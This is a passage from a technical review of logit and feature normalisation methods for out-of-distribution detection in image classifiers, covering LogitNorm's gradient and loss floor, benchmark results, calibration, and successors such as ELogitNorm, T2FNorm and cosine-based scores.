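Since moving along $f$ doesn't change the loss, the gradient must be at right angles to $f$. Write $\hat f$ for $f/\|f\|$, $p$ for the probabilities inside the loss, and $e_y$ for the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The chain rule gives

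$$\nabla_f L = \frac{1}{\tau \|f\|} \left( I - \hat f \hat f^\top \right) (p - e_y).$$

The first bracket removes any component of the gradient along $f$. For $f = (2, 1, 0)$ and $\tau = 1$, the gradient is (−0.10, 0.20, 0.09), whose dot product with $f$ is zero. The ordinary cross-entropy gradient is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09), and a descent step using it directly lengthens $f$.

*PACE* (2026) derives the same formula for embeddings trained on cosines and concludes that such training has no radial gradient to first order. A real training step has a finite size, however, so it still lengthens the vector slightly. In the example, a step of size 1 increases the length from 2.236 to 2.249. With LogitNorm, the loss therefore no longer directly rewards larger logits, but their length can still change.

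Wei and colleagues also describe the loss as softmax with an input-dependent temperature, $\tau\|f\|$. With $\tau = 0.04$, the temperature is 0.09 for the logit vector (2, 1, 0) and 0.45 for (10, 5, 0), which cancels their difference in length. At test time both vectors get the same temperature, usually 1, so the difference in length affects the softmax output again.

There is a close relation to the cosine classifiers discussed earlier. If the class weights are equally long and equally spaced and there are no biases, the logit norm is, as before, a constant times $\|z_{\text{in}}\|$, and the normalised logit is

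$$\frac{f_k}{\|f\|} = \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}} \, \cos\phi_k,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the angle between $z_{\text{in}}$ and the weight of class $k$. So under these conditions LogitNorm is a cosine classifier with a scale of $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}/\tau$. For CIFAR-10 and $\tau = 0.04$ the scale is 23.7, not far from the 32 that worked best for Techapanurak and colleagues.

### How low the loss can go

Fixing the length of the logits puts a floor under the loss. After the division, the vector has length $1/\tau$, so each entry lies between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$. Wei and colleagues give the true class the highest possible value and every other class the lowest, and obtain

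$$L \ge \log\left(1 + (K-1)\, e^{-2/\tau}\right).$$

For $K = 10$ and $\tau = 1$ this is 0.797.

The lowest loss a network can reach is higher than this bound. Reaching the bound would take a logit vector with $K$ entries of size $1/\tau$, which has length $\sqrt{K}/\tau$, but normalized logits have length $1/\tau$. The derivation below is original and not part of Wei and colleagues' paper.

Let $a = f/(\tau\|f\|)$, a vector of length $1/\tau$. The loss is

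$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-(a_y - a_j)}\Big).$$

The exponential is convex, so for a given average lead of the true class over the others, the sum is smallest when all the leads are equal. The average lead is the dot product of $a$ with a vector that has 1 for the true class and $-1/(K-1)$ for every other class. That vector has length $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the average lead is at most $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}/\tau$. It reaches this limit when $a$ points the same way as the other vector, and in that case the leads are also equal. Hence

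$$L_{\min} = \log\left(1 + (K-1)\, \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}\right)\right).$$

For $K = 10$ and $\tau = 1$, the lowest reachable loss is 1.42, nearly twice the published bound. The table shows how this minimum changes with $\tau$, along with the highest probability the true class can reach during training.

| $\tau$ | Published bound, 10 classes | Reachable loss, 10 classes | Highest probability, 10 classes | Reachable loss, 100 classes | Highest probability, 100 classes |
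|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.797 | 1.420 | 0.24 | 3.617 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.739 | 0.48 | 2.658 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0002 | above 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 0.04 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | above 0.999 | below 0.0001 | above 0.999 |

At $\tau = 1$, a CIFAR-10 network can't give the correct class a probability above 24% during training, however well it has learned the image. This limit keeps the training loss above a minimum value, and Wei and colleagues expect a high minimum to make optimisation difficult. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, detection was worse at large $\tau$.

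The floor on the loss rules out temperatures near 1, but it is already negligible at $\tau = 0.1$, so it doesn't explain a choice as low as 0.04. Very small temperatures cause other problems. The gradient contains a factor of $1/\tau$, which is 25 at $\tau = 0.04$ and 1,000 at $\tau = 0.001$. Kornblith and colleagues found training with a cosine classifier unstable at temperatures below 0.05 until they multiplied the loss by the temperature. A very small $\tau$ also lets the loss vanish before the classes are well separated, after which training does little to separate them further. At $\tau = 0.001$, a lead of 0.01 between normalised logits reduces a competing class's term to $e^{-10}$, while at $\tau = 0.04$ this takes a lead of 0.4.

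Within the workable range, the temperature was chosen empirically. Wei and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.05, using images of Gaussian noise as the validation set, and settled on 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues searched between 0.03 and 0.06 on ImageNet, and held-out accuracy stayed between 80.3% and 80.4%. Testing each value requires training a new network, which Wei and colleagues list as a limitation.

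### Detection results

Wei and colleagues trained a WRN-40-2 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 with each loss, using five random seeds per experiment. The table shows FPR95 averaged over textures, house numbers and four sets of scene images. The ODIN detector computes the MSP at a temperature of 1,000 after making a tiny change to the image.

| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
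|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.52 | 15.65 | 79.82 | 58.49 |
| ODIN | 40.32 | 12.95 | 70.71 | 58.13 |
| Energy | 26.82 | 19.14 | 70.87 | 65.46 |
| GradNorm | 58.98 | 17.78 | 87.01 | 61.89 |

With the MSP, LogitNorm cut the FPR95 by 33.87 points on CIFAR-10 and by 21.33 on CIFAR-100. The AUROC rose from 91.6% to 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1% to 85.7% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy barely changed, at 94.69% against 94.75% on CIFAR-10 and 75.12% against 75.23% on CIFAR-100. For other networks trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 also fell, from 47.7% to 15.8% with a ResNet-34 and from 50.4% to 18.6% with a DenseNet.

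The largest reduction in FPR95 given in the paper's abstract, 42.30 points, comes from a single test, CIFAR-10 against SVHN house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 50.33% to 8.03%.

The size of the improvement also depends on the score. The energy score already makes good use of length in an ordinary network, and LogitNorm reduced its CIFAR-10 FPR95 by only 7.7 points. Switching from energy on a cross-entropy network to LogitNorm would have reduced FPR95 by 11 points with the MSP or 14 with ODIN. Those reductions are still large, but much smaller than the one from training with LogitNorm while keeping the MSP as the score.

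On CIFAR-100 the gains were uneven. The FPR95 fell by 54 points on cropped LSUN scenes, from 67.9% to 13.9%, but only from 81.1% to 80.2% on Places365. The commonly used cropped LSUN images have a black frame, which may have made them easier to detect if Wei and colleagues used the same files. Across the other five sets, the average FPR95 fell by 15 points, from 82.2% to 67.4%. On CIFAR-10, Places365 was also the hardest of the six sets for the LogitNorm network, but its FPR95 still fell by nearly half, from 60.2% to 31.6%. All six sets are far from the training data, so these results provide little evidence about near-OOD detection.

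The energy score also needed a lower temperature. Wei and colleagues used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100 instead of the usual 1, probably because a LogitNorm network produces short logits. For example, ten centred logits that point towards one class might have a length of 1.48 for a familiar input and 0.49 for an unfamiliar one. At $T = 1$ the energy scores are 2.47 and 2.32, both close to $\log 10 = 2.30$, the score when all logits are zero. At $T = 0.1$ they are 1.40 and 0.47, almost the same as the largest logits. At high temperatures the energy of short, centred logits is close to a constant plus a multiple of the squared logit norm, so it depends on their length and hardly at all on whether one class leads.

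Wei and colleagues also compared LogitNorm with Generalized ODIN (GODIN), which divides a cosine for each class by a learned function of the features and scores inputs by the largest cosine. GODIN's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 25.24% and LogitNorm's was 15.65%. Their caption attributes the LogitNorm result to the ODIN score, but this is probably a mistake, since the figures are identical to their MSP results and their discussion names the MSP. With the actual ODIN result of 12.95%, LogitNorm's advantage would be larger.

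### LogitNorm widens the relative gap in length

The length of the logit vector is informative after training with LogitNorm, even though the loss doesn't depend on it. Wei and colleagues averaged the logit norms of CIFAR-10 images (ID) and SVHN images (OOD), and compared LogitNorm with a simpler remedy, the norm penalty, which adds $\lambda\|f\|$ to the ordinary loss with $\lambda = 0.05$.

| Loss | Logit norm, ID | Logit norm, OOD | Ratio | Average FPR95, MSP | Average AUROC, MSP |
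|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.17 | 49.52 | 91.55 |
| Norm penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 57.62 | 73.27 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.02 | 15.65 | 96.91 |

LogitNorm makes all the logit vectors much shorter, but it shortens those of unfamiliar images proportionally more. The gap in length between familiar and unfamiliar images shrinks from 1.89 to 0.99, while the ratio rises from 1.17 to 3.02. The norm penalty also produces short vectors, but they are about equally short for both kinds of image, and detection gets worse than with cross-entropy. Small logits alone are therefore not enough to improve detection. Wei and colleagues add that training with a penalty sometimes fails to converge if $\lambda$ is large.

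The lowest-loss derivation shows how these lengths affect the MSP. At test time the logits have length $\|f\|$ instead of $1/\tau$, so the highest possible probability at $T = 1$ is

$$\text{MSP} \le \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left(-\|f\|\sqrt{K/(K-1)}\right)}.$$

At the average norms in the table, the limits on the MSP under cross-entropy are above 0.999 for both ID and OOD images, so the norm hardly restricts it. Under the norm penalty, the limits are 0.45 and 0.41, which are too close for the norm to separate the two groups well. Under LogitNorm, they are 0.35 and 0.16, so an OOD image with the average logit norm of 0.49 can't have an MSP above 0.16, whichever way its logits point. Single images can exceed these limits if their logit norms are above average. In Wei and colleagues' example, an ID image had an MSP of 0.66 and an OOD image 0.14 under LogitNorm, compared with 1.0 for both under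 cross-entropy.

The MSP of a LogitNorm network depends on length more than the MSP of an ordinary network does, because its softmax outputs are far from saturated. Wei and colleagues accurately describe their method as decoupling the influence of the logit norm from training, but the norm's influence on detection grows.

In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) also found this pattern when they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured both feature norms and logit norms.

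| Loss | Feature norm, ID | Feature norm, OOD | Logit norm, ID | Logit norm, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 10.25 | 8.22 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 1.98 | 0.80 |

With LogitNorm, the ratio of ID to OOD length rose from 1.13 to 2.83 for the features and from 1.25 to 2.53 for the logits, so most of the change happened in the features. Feature vectors became 3.2 times shorter for ID images and 7.9 times shorter for OOD images. The ID logits became 5.2 times shorter, and smaller class weights account for their additional shrinkage. The larger ratio of feature lengths also helps explain why LogitNorm improved GradNorm so much, since that score has the L1 feature norm as a factor.

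Regmi and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on the restored length, using a related method of their own that normalises the feature vector in training instead of the logits. Scoring with unnormalised features gave an average FPR95 of 19.7%. Normalising the features at scoring time as well, so that the detector could not use length, raised it to 48.7%, not much better than the 53.4% of an ordinary network. This ablation is better evidence for the role of length than the tables of norms, because averages don't show how much the feature lengths of individual images overlap.

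### Why would unfamiliar inputs get shorter logits?

Wei and colleagues explain theoretically why cross-entropy training increases the norm of the logits, but they leave a rigorous explanation of why LogitNorm improves detection to future work. Researchers who studied similar losses have offered several partial explanations.

Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021), in *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, noticed the puzzle in networks trained with cosine similarity. They used the length of the embedding before normalisation to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This task differs from OOD detection, but it also tests whether length indicates confidence.

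| Training loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The AUROC of the embedding's length was as high or higher in the network whose loss did not depend on length than in the one whose loss did, and the difference was largest on CIFAR-100. Scott and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous image resembles training images with several different labels, which pull its embedding in different directions. If the pulls roughly cancel, the embedding ends up near the origin.

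That can't happen to an embedding that training updates directly, because steps at right angles to a vector never shorten it. The cancellation would have to take place in the network's shared weights. For example, an unfamiliar image may activate some units that push the output towards one class and others that push it towards another, and these contributions largely cancel, leaving a short vector. Scott and colleagues present this as an intuition and do not test it.

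The gradient is perpendicular to the logit vector, which suggests a second explanation. Draganov and colleagues showed that embeddings trained on cosine similarity grow with repeated updates, so inputs like those the network sees often should end up with longer embeddings. In one of their simulations, embeddings with many close neighbours tended to be long, and none were short. The LogitNorm gradient has the same form, so the argument may carry over to logits.

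However, LogitNorm vectors are much shorter than ordinary ones, so growth can't be the full explanation. Weight decay may shrink all the outputs, while repeated updates restore the length only for inputs similar to the training images. Neither paper tests this for LogitNorm.

Regmi and colleagues propose a third explanation, similar to Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis. They suggest that training on normalised vectors encourages the network to activate a certain set of learned features for familiar images, so an unfamiliar image that lacks those features gets a short vector. The measured norms are consistent with this explanation, but also with the other two.

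There is some evidence that the loss leaves fewer units active. On ImageNet, Kornblith and colleagues found that 92.8% of a ResNet-50's last-layer activations were non-zero after ordinary training and fewer than 25% after training with normalised logits. Class separation also rose from 0.35 to 0.52, on an index that is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as images in general and 1 if they coincide. When each class relies on fewer units, an image that lacks the right patterns may produce little activation. But Kornblith and colleagues measured only ImageNet images, so their results don't show what happens to OOD inputs.

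*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the logit norm depends on the norm of the feature vector $z$. The logit norm is at most the feature norm times the largest singular value of the class weight matrix, plus the norm of the bias vector. It is at least the feature norm times the smallest singular value, minus the norm of the bias vector. These singular values are the most and least that the matrix can stretch a vector. In the paper's ResNets, the biases were only 2% to 4% as large as the largest singular value, and the logit and feature norms were roughly proportional. When the network has more features than classes, the lower bound holds for $\|z_{\text{in}}\|$, the norm of the part of $z$ in the span of the weights, because the rest of $z$ adds nothing to the logits.

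They conclude that LogitNorm in effect divides by the features' distance from the origin, and that this encourages the features to collapse towards it. The proportionality supports the first claim but not the second. If the biases are negligible, changing the length of $z$ doesn't change the loss, so the loss gradient has no component towards the origin. Any pull in that direction must come from something else, such as weight decay. Ding and colleagues did find OOD features near the origin, but they also found them there after ordinary cross-entropy training.

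### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that 80% of the predictions made with a probability of 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error is the average difference between probability and accuracy across bins of predictions, here 15, grouped by their top probability. Temperature scaling is meant to reduce this error by dividing all logits by one constant, chosen on held-out ID images.

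| ID data | Temperature scaling | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Before | 3.20% | 66.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | After | 0.66% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | Before | 11.69% | 70.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | After | 2.18% | 1.67% |

Before scaling, LogitNorm replaces overconfidence with extreme underconfidence, so its raw probabilities can't be taken literally. The CIFAR-10 network is right 94.7% of the time. If it is underconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its accuracy minus its average top probability, which puts that average at about 28%. The same calculation gives about 5% for CIFAR-100.

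After scaling, LogitNorm has the lower calibration error on both datasets, by 0.25 and 0.51 percentage points. However, the scaling that corrects the probabilities for ID images also raises those for OOD images. For example, a temperature of 0.1 multiplies every logit by ten. For an unfamiliar CIFAR-10 input with a logit norm of 0.49, this raises the highest possible probability from 0.16 to 0.95. The network therefore makes nearly uniform predictions on unfamiliar images before scaling, but has low calibration error only after it.

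The calibration benefit did not appear on ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues measured a calibration error of 4.9% with normalised logits after temperature scaling, compared with 2.7% for ordinary softmax. Before scaling, the errors were 6.9% and 7.3% respectively. The low unscaled error of 6.9% suggests that they kept the normalisation at test time. In that case, every image's logits had the same length, and temperature scaling could not use any confidence information in the length. That may be why their result differs from Wei and colleagues', but the dataset and architecture were also different.

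## Where does logit normalization fall short, and do its successors do better?

Later experiments reproduced LogitNorm's gains on CIFAR-10, but its results on other data are mixed. In 2023 Zhang and Xiang tested it on CIFAR-100 with two architectures other than the WRN-40-2 that Wei and colleagues mainly used. On a ResNet-34, LogitNorm had an AUROC of 77.79%, compared with 81.62% for MSP on an ordinary network. On a DenseNet, LogitNorm had 81.82% and MSP had 78.84%. MaxLogit on the ordinary network had a higher AUROC than LogitNorm on both architectures, with 83.28% and 82.96%, so LogitNorm's gain on the DenseNet disappears when the baseline is MaxLogit instead of MSP.

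Regmi and colleagues trained three architectures with LogitNorm, five times each, and averaged the results over nine OOD sets. With the MSP, LogitNorm lowered the mean FPR95 from cross-entropy's 51.9% to 22.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 79.4% to 67.6% on CIFAR-100. With the energy score, however, it raised the mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 34.5% to 55.3%, and from 30.3% to 73.9% on the DenseNet alone. A poor choice of temperature may explain much of this failure. Regmi and colleagues describe their energy score as parameter-free, which suggests a temperature of 1, but Wei and colleagues had needed a much lower temperature for LogitNorm's short logits.

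LogitNorm's results differ between near and far OOD data. Zhang and colleagues included LogitNorm in OpenOOD v1.5. The table shows AUROCs with the MSP as the score, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The last column is for Extended Logit Normalization (ELogitNorm), a successor that Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025.

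| ID data | OOD type | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 | 92.33 | 92.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 | 96.74 | 96.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27 | 78.47 | 79.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 | 81.53 | 84.51 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34 | 82.66 | 83.06 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13 | 93.04 | 93.58 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02 | 74.62 | 76.88 |
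| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.23 | 91.54 | 93.19 |

LogitNorm improved far-OOD detection on all four datasets, by 2.9 to 6.3 points. It improved near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10 and made it slightly worse on the other three. On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD loss came entirely from SSB-hard, where the AUROC fell from 72.1% to 67.5%, while on NINCO it rose from 80.0% to 81.7%. LogitNorm may help less with near-OOD images because an image from a closely related class activates most of the features of a known class, so its logit vector isn't short.

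RotPred, another training method in the same benchmark, trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated as well as to classify it. On ImageNet-1K, it had a higher AUROC than LogitNorm on near-OOD data (76.5%) but a lower one on far-OOD data (90.0%). Generalized ODIN, also a training method, did worse on both, with 70.8% and 85.5%.

### The two kinds of collapse

Ding and colleagues attribute LogitNorm's limits to two kinds of feature collapse. One is dimensional collapse, in which the features vary along only a few directions. On CIFAR-10, the training features of a ResNet-18 had more directions with almost no variation after LogitNorm than after their own method. They argue that this discards information that other detectors need. Neural collapse would also leave a ten-class network with only nine directions of variation between classes, so the difference is one of degree.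 They do not directly test whether the extra collapse causes the weaker detection.

In origin collapse, the features of OOD images gather near zero, as they also do after ordinary training. Ding and colleagues plotted this for SVHN images on a CIFAR-10 network with only two features, so the plot did not distort the geometry. Treating short OOD vectors as a defect is odd because they help the MSP on a LogitNorm network, but they could harm a detector that compares directions or distances between features.

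### Replacing the norm with the distance to the decision boundary

ELogitNorm divides the logits by the distance between the feature vector and the decision boundaries, so that an image near a boundary counts as uncertain wherever it lies in feature space. A decision boundary between two classes is the set of feature vectors for which their logits are equal. If $m$ is the predicted class, the average distance from $z$ to its boundaries with the other classes is

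$$D(z) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \ne m} \frac{|(w_m - w_i) \cdot z + b_m - b_i|}{\|w_m - w_i\|}.$$

The numerator is the lead of the predicted class over class $i$, and the denominator converts that lead into a distance. The loss is cross-entropy on the logits divided by $D(z)$, with no temperature to tune:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/D(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k/D(z)}}.$$

In the earlier three-class example, the familiar input has logits of 16, 2.39 and −18.39, and any two class weights are 3.46 apart. The input's distances to the two boundaries are 3.93 and 9.93, which average 6.93. Dividing the logits by this average gives scaled logits of 2.31, 0.34 and −2.65. Input A, which points in the same direction but has a length of only 3, has an average distance of 2.08 and the same scaled logits.

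This is no accident. If the weights are equally long and equally spaced and there are no biases, the formula simplifies to

$$D(z) = \frac{f_m}{\|w\|} \sqrt{\frac{K}{2(K-1)}},$$

so ELogitNorm divides every logit by a constant multiple of the largest one. Ding and colleagues do not derive this, but it shows that their loss ignores feature length just as LogitNorm does.

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm respond differently to the length of the class weights. Doubling all the weights leaves $f/\|f\|$ unchanged, so LogitNorm needs a fixed temperature to sharpen its probabilities. With ELogitNorm, doubling the weights doubles the logits but doesn't move the boundaries, so the scaled logits double too. The weight length therefore acts as a learned temperature, which is why ELogitNorm doesn't need a temperature setting. This may also contribute to its better results.

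Ding and colleagues' theoretical explanation of why their method avoids collapse to a point uses the wrong divisor for LogitNorm. They say that LogitNorm's divisor is zero only at the origin, whereas theirs, $D(z)$, is zero on a 503-dimensional space of feature vectors for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. But LogitNorm divides by the length of the logits, not of the features. The ten logits depend on at most ten directions in the 512-dimensional feature space, so they can all be zero on a space of at least 502 dimensions, and the two methods barely differ in this respect.

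### What ELogitNorm gains

With MSP as the score, ELogitNorm beat LogitNorm in seven of the table's eight rows, but some margins are tiny. The CIFAR-10 near-OOD average of 92.89% also doesn't match the results for its two datasets, 91.05% on CIFAR-100 and 93.77% on Tiny ImageNet, which average 92.41%. If the average is 92.41%, the two methods are practically tied on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. ELogitNorm's clearest gains are about three points on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100 and about two on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K.

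Much of the case for ELogitNorm is that it works with many scores, whereas LogitNorm often does badly with them. Ding and colleagues tested six scores: MSP, ReAct, KNN, SCALE, GEN (computed from the softmax probabilities) and fDBD (computed from distances to the decision boundaries). The next table compares the best of the six on each network.

| ID data | OOD type | Best score after cross-entropy | Best score after ELogitNorm |
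|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.6 (KNN) | 92.4 (GEN) |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 93.2 (fDBD) | 96.9 (SCALE) |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 81.3 (GEN) | 80.1 (KNN) |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 82.4 (KNN) | 85.4 (fDBD) |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 84.8 (SCALE) | 83.3 (fDBD) |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 94.5 (fDBD) | 96.1 (KNN) |

For near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, someone who can choose any detector would therefore do better with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, ELogitNorm lowered the near-OOD AUROC of all six scores, although the paper's supplement describes consistent improvement on both near and far data. The worst case was ReAct with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, where the FPR95 rose from 61.3% to 74.8%.

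A harder test also counts images of known classes with a changed appearance, such as drawings or corrupted photographs, as ID. In this test on ImageNet-200, near-OOD AUROC was 54.4% for cross-entropy, 51.9% for LogitNorm and 52.3% for ELogitNorm, all close to guessing. Far-OOD AUROC was 66.1%, 72.4% and 73.6%, respectively. LogitNorm and ELogitNorm still help with images that are very different from the training data, but they don't help to separate a new class from a known class in a new style.

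ELogitNorm recovers most of the accuracy that LogitNorm loses. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.47% with cross-entropy, 76.06% with LogitNorm and 77.37% with ELogitNorm. Dividing the logits by $D(z)$ at test time also gives ELogitNorm the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10, 1.8%. With raw logits, its error is 26.7%, compared with 3.3% for cross-entropy and 58.7% for LogitNorm. A system would therefore need the scaled logits for its probabilities and the raw outputs for detection.

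The extra computation is modest, about 10% more operations for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K and under 1% on CIFAR-100. Ding and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves and used only ResNets, so the results provide little evidence about transformers.

### T2FNorm: normalise the features, then score the raw ones

Regmi and colleagues apply the normalisation one step earlier. T2FNorm, short for train-time feature normalization, divides the feature vector by its length and by a temperature $\tau = 0.1$ before the last layer, but drops the division by length when it scores an input for detection:

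$$f_{\text{train}} = \frac{W^\top z}{\tau \|z\|} + b, \qquad f_{\text{score}} = \frac{W^\top z}{\tau} + b.$$

The predicted class still comes from the normalised features, so one pass through the network gives two sets of logits.

After training on CIFAR-10, the average feature norm was 0.90 for ID images and 0.15 for OOD images. The ratio, 6.0, is about twice LogitNorm's. Suppose an input has normalised logits of 8 for one class and 0 for the other nine, with no biases, which gives an MSP of 0.997. Scoring multiplies these logits by the raw feature norm. A norm of 0.90 gives logits of 7.2 and 0 and an MSP of 0.993, while a norm of 0.15 gives logits of 1.2 and 0 and an MSP of 0.27. Keeping the normalisation during scoring would give an MSP of 0.997 in both cases, which is why it ruined detection in the earlier ablation.

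T2FNorm differs from the cosine classifier of Techapanurak and colleagues in three ways. It uses a fixed temperature instead of one predicted for each input, it leaves the class weights unnormalised, and it restores feature length for scoring. The unnormalised weights help explain why it is compatible with other detectors. Under LogitNorm, weight decay can make the weights very small, because their overall length barely affects the loss. The average positive weight was 0.03 with LogitNorm, 0.11 with cross-entropy and 0.28 with T2FNorm. Regmi and colleagues suggest that LogitNorm's small, even weights allow irrelevant features to affect the score.

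There may be another reason to normalise features instead of logits. Any activation that doesn't affect the logits still lengthens $z$, so under T2FNorm it shrinks all the training logits. This usually raises the loss for an image that the network already classifies correctly, so training should tend to remove such activation. LogitNorm doesn't have this effect because its divisor depends only on the logits. Nobody has tested how much this effect contributes to the lower norms.

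| Mean FPR95 over three architectures | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 51.9 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 34.5 | 55.3 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-100, MSP | 79.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 75.0 | 68.5 | 63.0 |

T2FNorm beats LogitNorm by two or three points with the MSP and by much more with energy. Dividing by $\tau$ during scoring multiplies the logits by ten (apart from the biases), which has nearly the same effect as lowering the energy temperature to 0.1. Part of the gap with energy may therefore come from the temperature rather than from better features. These averages also mix near and far OOD data, so we can't tell from them whether T2FNorm avoids LogitNorm's near-OOD losses.

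### Using the raw norm alone as the score

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, proposed nearly the same training method at about the same time. They normalise the features during training without an extra scale, and use the L2 norm of the raw feature vector as the detection score.

They explain the benefit through neural collapse, which tends to remove differences in feature length between images, including differences that could indicate familiarity. Normalising the features removes this pressure. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the spread of feature norms shrank during ordinary training but grew when they normalised the features.

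The decoupling concerns only the length of the feature vector, and its direction can still collapse. Haas and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with normalised features and weights still showed neural collapse. Their explanation of what length measures is also incomplete. They sorted training images by final feature norm and found that the longest feature vectors had moved furthest from epoch to epoch. They expected this, because steps at right angles to a vector lengthen it. But the same change of angle moves a long vector further than a short one, so part of the correlation follows from length itself.

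On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way for 60 epochs had an AUROC of 97.4% against SVHN and 88.7% against CIFAR-100. In the same comparison, Haas and colleagues list 97.1% and 91.0% for a ResNet-18 trained with LogitNorm. The norm alone matched LogitNorm on far-OOD data (SVHN) but did worse on near-OOD data (CIFAR-100). A ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs reached 98.6% and 90.4%.

### Combining the norm with the Mahalanobis distance

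Noh, Jeong and Lee, in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, normalise both the features and the class weights during training. For detection they divide the raw feature norm by a Mahalanobis distance:

$$\text{COD}(x) = \frac{\|z\|}{\text{MD}(x)}.$$

The score divides the length of the feature vector by MD, the product of the Mahalanobis distances measured after each block of the network. A familiar input should have a long feature vector and lie close to a class mean, so it gets a high score. At the last layer, the method scales the features to length one before measuring the distance. This keeps the short vectors of OOD inputs from getting small distances, and length then affects the score only through the numerator.

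They also argue that $\|z\|$ is proportional to the probability that the input is in-distribution (ID). The probability of a class given an ID input is a fraction whose denominator is the probability of being ID. A cosine logit is a fraction whose denominator is $\|z\|$, so they match the two denominators. But equal fractions can have different denominators, and a cosine, unlike a probability, can be negative, so the argument is better read as motivation for the experiments. In one experiment, they blended CIFAR-10 images with SVHN images, and the feature norm fell steadily as the share of SVHN grew.

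On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, COD averaged 99.6% AUROC over six OOD sets, compared with 99.0% for Generalized ODIN and 95.1% for an earlier Mahalanobis detector. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 98.3%, 97.4% and 93.4%, respectively. Five of the six sets were cropped or resized Tiny ImageNet and scene images, or the similar iSUN. Image processing leaves traces in such sets that the early blocks can detect, so these figures probably overstate how well COD recognizes new classes.

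Noh and colleagues' test on ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, supports this caution. Using rotated training images as stand-ins for OOD data, they found that the distances from the earlier blocks did no better than guessing, so they kept only the distance from the last block. COD then averaged 92.5% over eight OOD sets, compared with 93.6% for the specialised method CSI. They do not report how well the norm and the distance work separately, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

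The method doesn't require training a network from scratch. Retraining the last block and classifier of an ordinary DenseNet for 20 epochs with the cosine loss gave similar detection results, but lowered accuracy by one point on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points on CIFAR-100.

### Normalising only at test time

All the methods so far remove length from training and keep it for detection. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, instead leave training unchanged and remove the length of the logits at test time. Their task is selective classification, in which the system declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. All the images belong to known classes, so the score has to separate correct from incorrect predictions.

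They subtract the mean logit $\bar f$, divide by a p-norm and take the largest result:

$$S(x) = \frac{\max_k f_k - \bar f}{\left(\sum_k |f_k - \bar f|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

The p-norm with $p = 2$ is the usual Euclidean length, and a larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest entries. The value of $p$ is chosen using labelled images held out from training, and fewer than 500 are enough for ImageNet. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.

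Suppose an ImageNet network gives one image a logit of 7.5 for its top class and 0 for the other 999. It gives a second image logits of 8 and 7 for two rival classes and −4 for the rest. The first prediction has no close competitor, yet both common scores prefer the second:

| Image | MaxLogit | MSP | p-norm score, $p = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear leader | 7.5 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Two close rivals | 8 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

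The MSP of the first image is low because 999 unlikely classes each receive a little probability. With a large $p$, the small logits hardly affect the p-norm, so the score mainly reflects how close the next-largest logits are to the largest.
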